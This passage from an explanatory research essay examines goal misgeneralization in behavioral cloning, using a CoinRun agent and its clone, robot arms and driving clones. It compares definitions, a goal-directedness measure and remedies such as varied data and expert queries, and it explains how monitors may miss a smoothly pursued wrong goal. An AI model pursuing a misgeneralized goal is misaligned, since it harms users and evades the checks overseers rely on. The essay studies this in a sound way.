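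Langosco and colleagues' definition uses only the trajectories and a reward for judging them. If we judge the original policy and its clone by whether they collect the coin, both must be classified the same way under the definition. Anyone who thinks a clone can't misgeneralize a goal would have to deny that the original did, or add a condition about training history to the definition.

Training history could still influence an observer's prior. Orseau and colleagues allow the prior to depend on background knowledge, so an observer who knows that a policy is a clone may consider a goal unlikely from the start. Strong evidence would outweigh such a prior. With the factor of eight million from Langosco and colleagues' grid world, an observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a goal would end with odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favor.

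Shah and colleagues' definition complicates the argument because it also requires that people could quickly tune the policy to collect the coin, and two networks with identical rollouts may not be equally easy to tune. The original may have learned to recognize coins while training on the reward, whereas the clone only had to learn what predicts the original's button presses. In the extreme case, the clone could be a table that lists the button probabilities for every screen, and light tuning would not teach it to collect coins. The original would then have misgeneralized its goal, while the clone, with exactly the same behavior, would have a capability failure.

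Even so, the verdicts would differ because of what the two systems currently contain, not because of how they learned it. A clone with the same weights would get the same verdict as the original under both definitions.

Training history is more useful for predicting what a real, imperfect clone will do. If the recordings came only from levels with the coin at the right-hand end, they would not determine what the clone does when the coin is somewhere else. The clone might run right, as the original does, or it might head for the coin, because the original always ran toward the coin in the recordings even though it ignores coins.

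### What is a clone supposed to do?

The reward in CoinRun shows what the agent should have done. Cloning has no reward, and researchers disagree about what a clone should achieve. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* divides the field into methods that reproduce the expert's behavior, such as cloning, and methods that infer the expert's hidden objective. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that some applications require perfect imitation, while in others a similar outcome may be enough. Only the second standard allows a clone to do better than its expert.

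*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) argues that for tasks such as moving objects, an imitator should reproduce the expert's effect on the environment, not the sequence of actions. It describes ordinary imitation as pointing the camera at the expert, and its proposed method as pointing the camera at what the expert is changing. For some tasks, such as dancing, a robot does need to learn the movements themselves.

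Researchers who study animal learning make the same distinction, calling copying the actions *imitation* and copying the outcome *emulation*. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes an experiment in which a demonstrator used a tool to get a reward out of a box and included some unnecessary actions. The subjects copied everything when the box was opaque, but when it was transparent, they could see which actions mattered and left out the rest. A learner can work out what an expert was trying to achieve only if it has enough information about what each action does, and recordings used for cloning often lack that information.

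Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The *ideal objective* is what the designers want, the *design objective* is what they train the system on, and the *revealed objective* is the one that best describes the system's behavior. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is a specification mistake, while goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

For a self-driving clone, the ideal objective might be to arrive safely, and the design objective is to match the expert's actions. The two can come apart, so some verdicts depend on which of them counts as the intended goal:

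| Case | Intended goal: do what the expert would do | Intended goal: achieve what the expert was after |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a clerk, which guesses where a parcel is | Succeeds as far as its inputs allow | Fails for lack of information |
| Gopher asking "What's 6?" | Arguably succeeds, since every example begins with a question | Fails, through a habit or a wrong goal |
| P2P skipping a button | Departs only slightly from the players | Fails, perhaps through a wrong goal |
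| Stalled car | Fails | Fails |
| Robot arm that takes the wrong object | Fails | Fails |

The perfect clone of the CoinRun agent shows that even the second standard can be ambiguous. The clone does what its expert would do, and it reaches the end of the level, which is apparently what the expert was after. It fails only by the standard of the people who wanted the original agent to collect coins. If they knowingly trained the clone on that agent, the clone has generalized perfectly and the problem is their choice of expert.

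Doing what the expert would do is also ambiguous, because it depends on the situations in which we compare the clone with the expert. If only the expert's recorded states count, held-out error measures success, and even the stalled car can do well. If the states that the clone reaches also count, somebody has to find out what the expert would have done in them, which is why DAgger collects expert labels for those states.

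For driving and robotics, the outcome is the more sensible standard, and benchmarks already use it when they count completed trips or tasks. Matching the author may be a better standard for a language model meant to continue a document. Choosing the standard before the test prevents researchers from picking whichever goal makes a failure look more interesting.

A model can also infer too much about what the expert wanted. If the character-based explanation of the GPT-4o case is right, the model failed because it generalized the apparent author's character, and it would have done less damage by imitating the narrow task more closely.

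### If any behavior maximizes something

A standard objection is that attributing a goal is too easy, because every policy is optimal for some goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. One can always write a utility function that values exactly those twitches most. *Goal Misgeneralization*'s first author, Rohin Shah, had already used the same observation to argue that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

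Shah and colleagues therefore require that the other task be non-trivial, but they don't define the word. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* comes close to putting a number on one part of it. The paper's measure compares how well a goal predicts the actions with how well random guessing does. For a single choice between two actions, it is

E[log p(action | goal)] − log(1/2)

where the probability comes from the best-fitting model of a system that pursues the goal with some degree of skill. If a mouse moves toward cheese 80% of the time, the first term is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, and the measure is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum.

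If a goal is easy to achieve by chance, achieving it is weak evidence that a system was pursuing it. In one of the paper's grid-world experiments, enlarging the goal region from one square to four lowered the optimal policy's score with respect to that goal. A goal that the policy's decisions can't affect gets a score of zero.

But the measure doesn't exclude every trivial goal. Suppose the stalled car chooses at each step whether to use the throttle. The goal "stay still" predicts every one of its choices, so the car gets the maximum score of 0.69 per step, as would a program that never used the throttle. A car that acts at random is unlikely to stay still, but a very simple rule is enough to keep it still. To exclude such cases, one has to compare the goal with simple rules, as the agents-and-devices test does, and not only with chance.

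*Measuring Goal-Directedness* excludes the twitching creature by defining goals over variables other than the system's own actions. This definition doesn't quite exclude the brake-light clone. The light is outside the clone but only repeats its last action, so the goal "keep the light as it is" predicts the clone's behavior perfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also acknowledges that measuring language models' goal-directedness toward their own text would not be very informative, which is another reason the "What's 6?" case is so hard to settle.

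A better requirement is that the goal predict behavior in situations the observer didn't use to choose it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests, as a topic for future work, that real goals may differ from spurious ones by continuing to predict behavior well when the situation changes. A utility function tailored to the recorded twitches doesn't predict the next one. "Run right" still predicted the agent's behavior when the wall in CoinRun became permeable.

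*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a further difficulty, which it calls granularity. If a mouse goes for a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always add more detail. Similarly, a robot arm's goal might be the Coke can, any red can, or whatever usually stands in that scene. No experiment can rule out every variant, but classifying a failure only requires distinguishing the variants that lead to different behavior in situations the system might face. Choosing between variants that predict the same behavior in all those situations has no practical consequences.

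### What the label changes

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that wrong goals need separate attention because the usual ways of improving a system can make them worse. Its example is a policy that plans with two learned models, one predicting the outcomes of its actions and the other predicting reward. Improving a poor outcome model makes the policy more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong thing.

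Most clones don't have two separate models, but the same reasoning applies to a robot arm that chooses an object and then tries to grasp it. Let w be the share of attempts in which it chooses the wrong object and g the probability that a grasp succeeds. If the right object brings a benefit B and the wrong one does harm H, the average result of an attempt is

g · [(1 − w)B − wH]

A better grasp increases g, which improves the result if the bracket is positive and worsens it if the bracket is negative. If the arm chooses wrongly 60% of the time, a better grasp does more harm than good when H exceeds two thirds of B. Better grasping would still be worthwhile for an arm that fetches soft drinks, because fetching the wrong one does little harm, but it might not be for an arm that hands instruments to a surgeon.

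A supervised shortcut can be as dangerous as a wrong goal. A car that brakes only when its brake light is already on can fail to stop for a pedestrian and kill them, even if it has no goal.

Researchers who develop remedies for clones mostly treat the failures as shortcuts. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) calls the copycat problem an instance of shortcut learning, and *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) tests one remedy on both image classifiers and cloned policies. *Physical AI* (2026) advises engineers to look for the cause of a failure in data coverage, history length, training choices and deployment shift rather than blame supervised learning itself. This advice suits every clone in the table, because three common remedies can work whether or not the failure is a wrong goal.

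More varied data helps if it breaks the correlation between the right action and the cue or unintended target. Placing coins randomly did this for the CoinRun agent, and filming an object from both cameras did it for a robot arm. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every kind of variety that will matter, since training always leaves many features of the world fixed.

*Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes removing the cue as a standard response to causal confusion. This works well for a dashboard light that the driver never needed, but less well for a route marker, which also shows the route. CoinRun has no comparable cue to remove, because every level has a right-hand end.

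Expert queries help if the policy reaches situations where the two possible rules or goals lead to different actions. In CoinRun's original training levels, even unlimited questions to a coin-collecting expert would not reveal whether the expert's goal was the coin or the end of the level. De Haan and colleagues queried the expert in states where their candidate policies chose different actions. For deployment, Shah and colleagues similarly suggest keeping many models that fit the training data and asking a person when their outputs differ. A flight assistant that kept both sets of weights would have asked Alice before booking from the new list. The method fails if all the models learned the same wrong rule, and it can become too cautious if it requires them all to agree.

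The label affects how engineers should monitor a system. An alarm that responds to hesitation or erratic movements may catch a stalled car, but it will miss a robot arm that smoothly picks up the wrong can. To catch that mistake, the monitor has to check which object the arm was supposed to take.

The distinction also affects how far engineers can rely on a barrier. Closing one road is enough to stop a car that only steers toward the next marker. If the car were pursuing the marker as a goal, engineers would have to block every route to it or change the goal.
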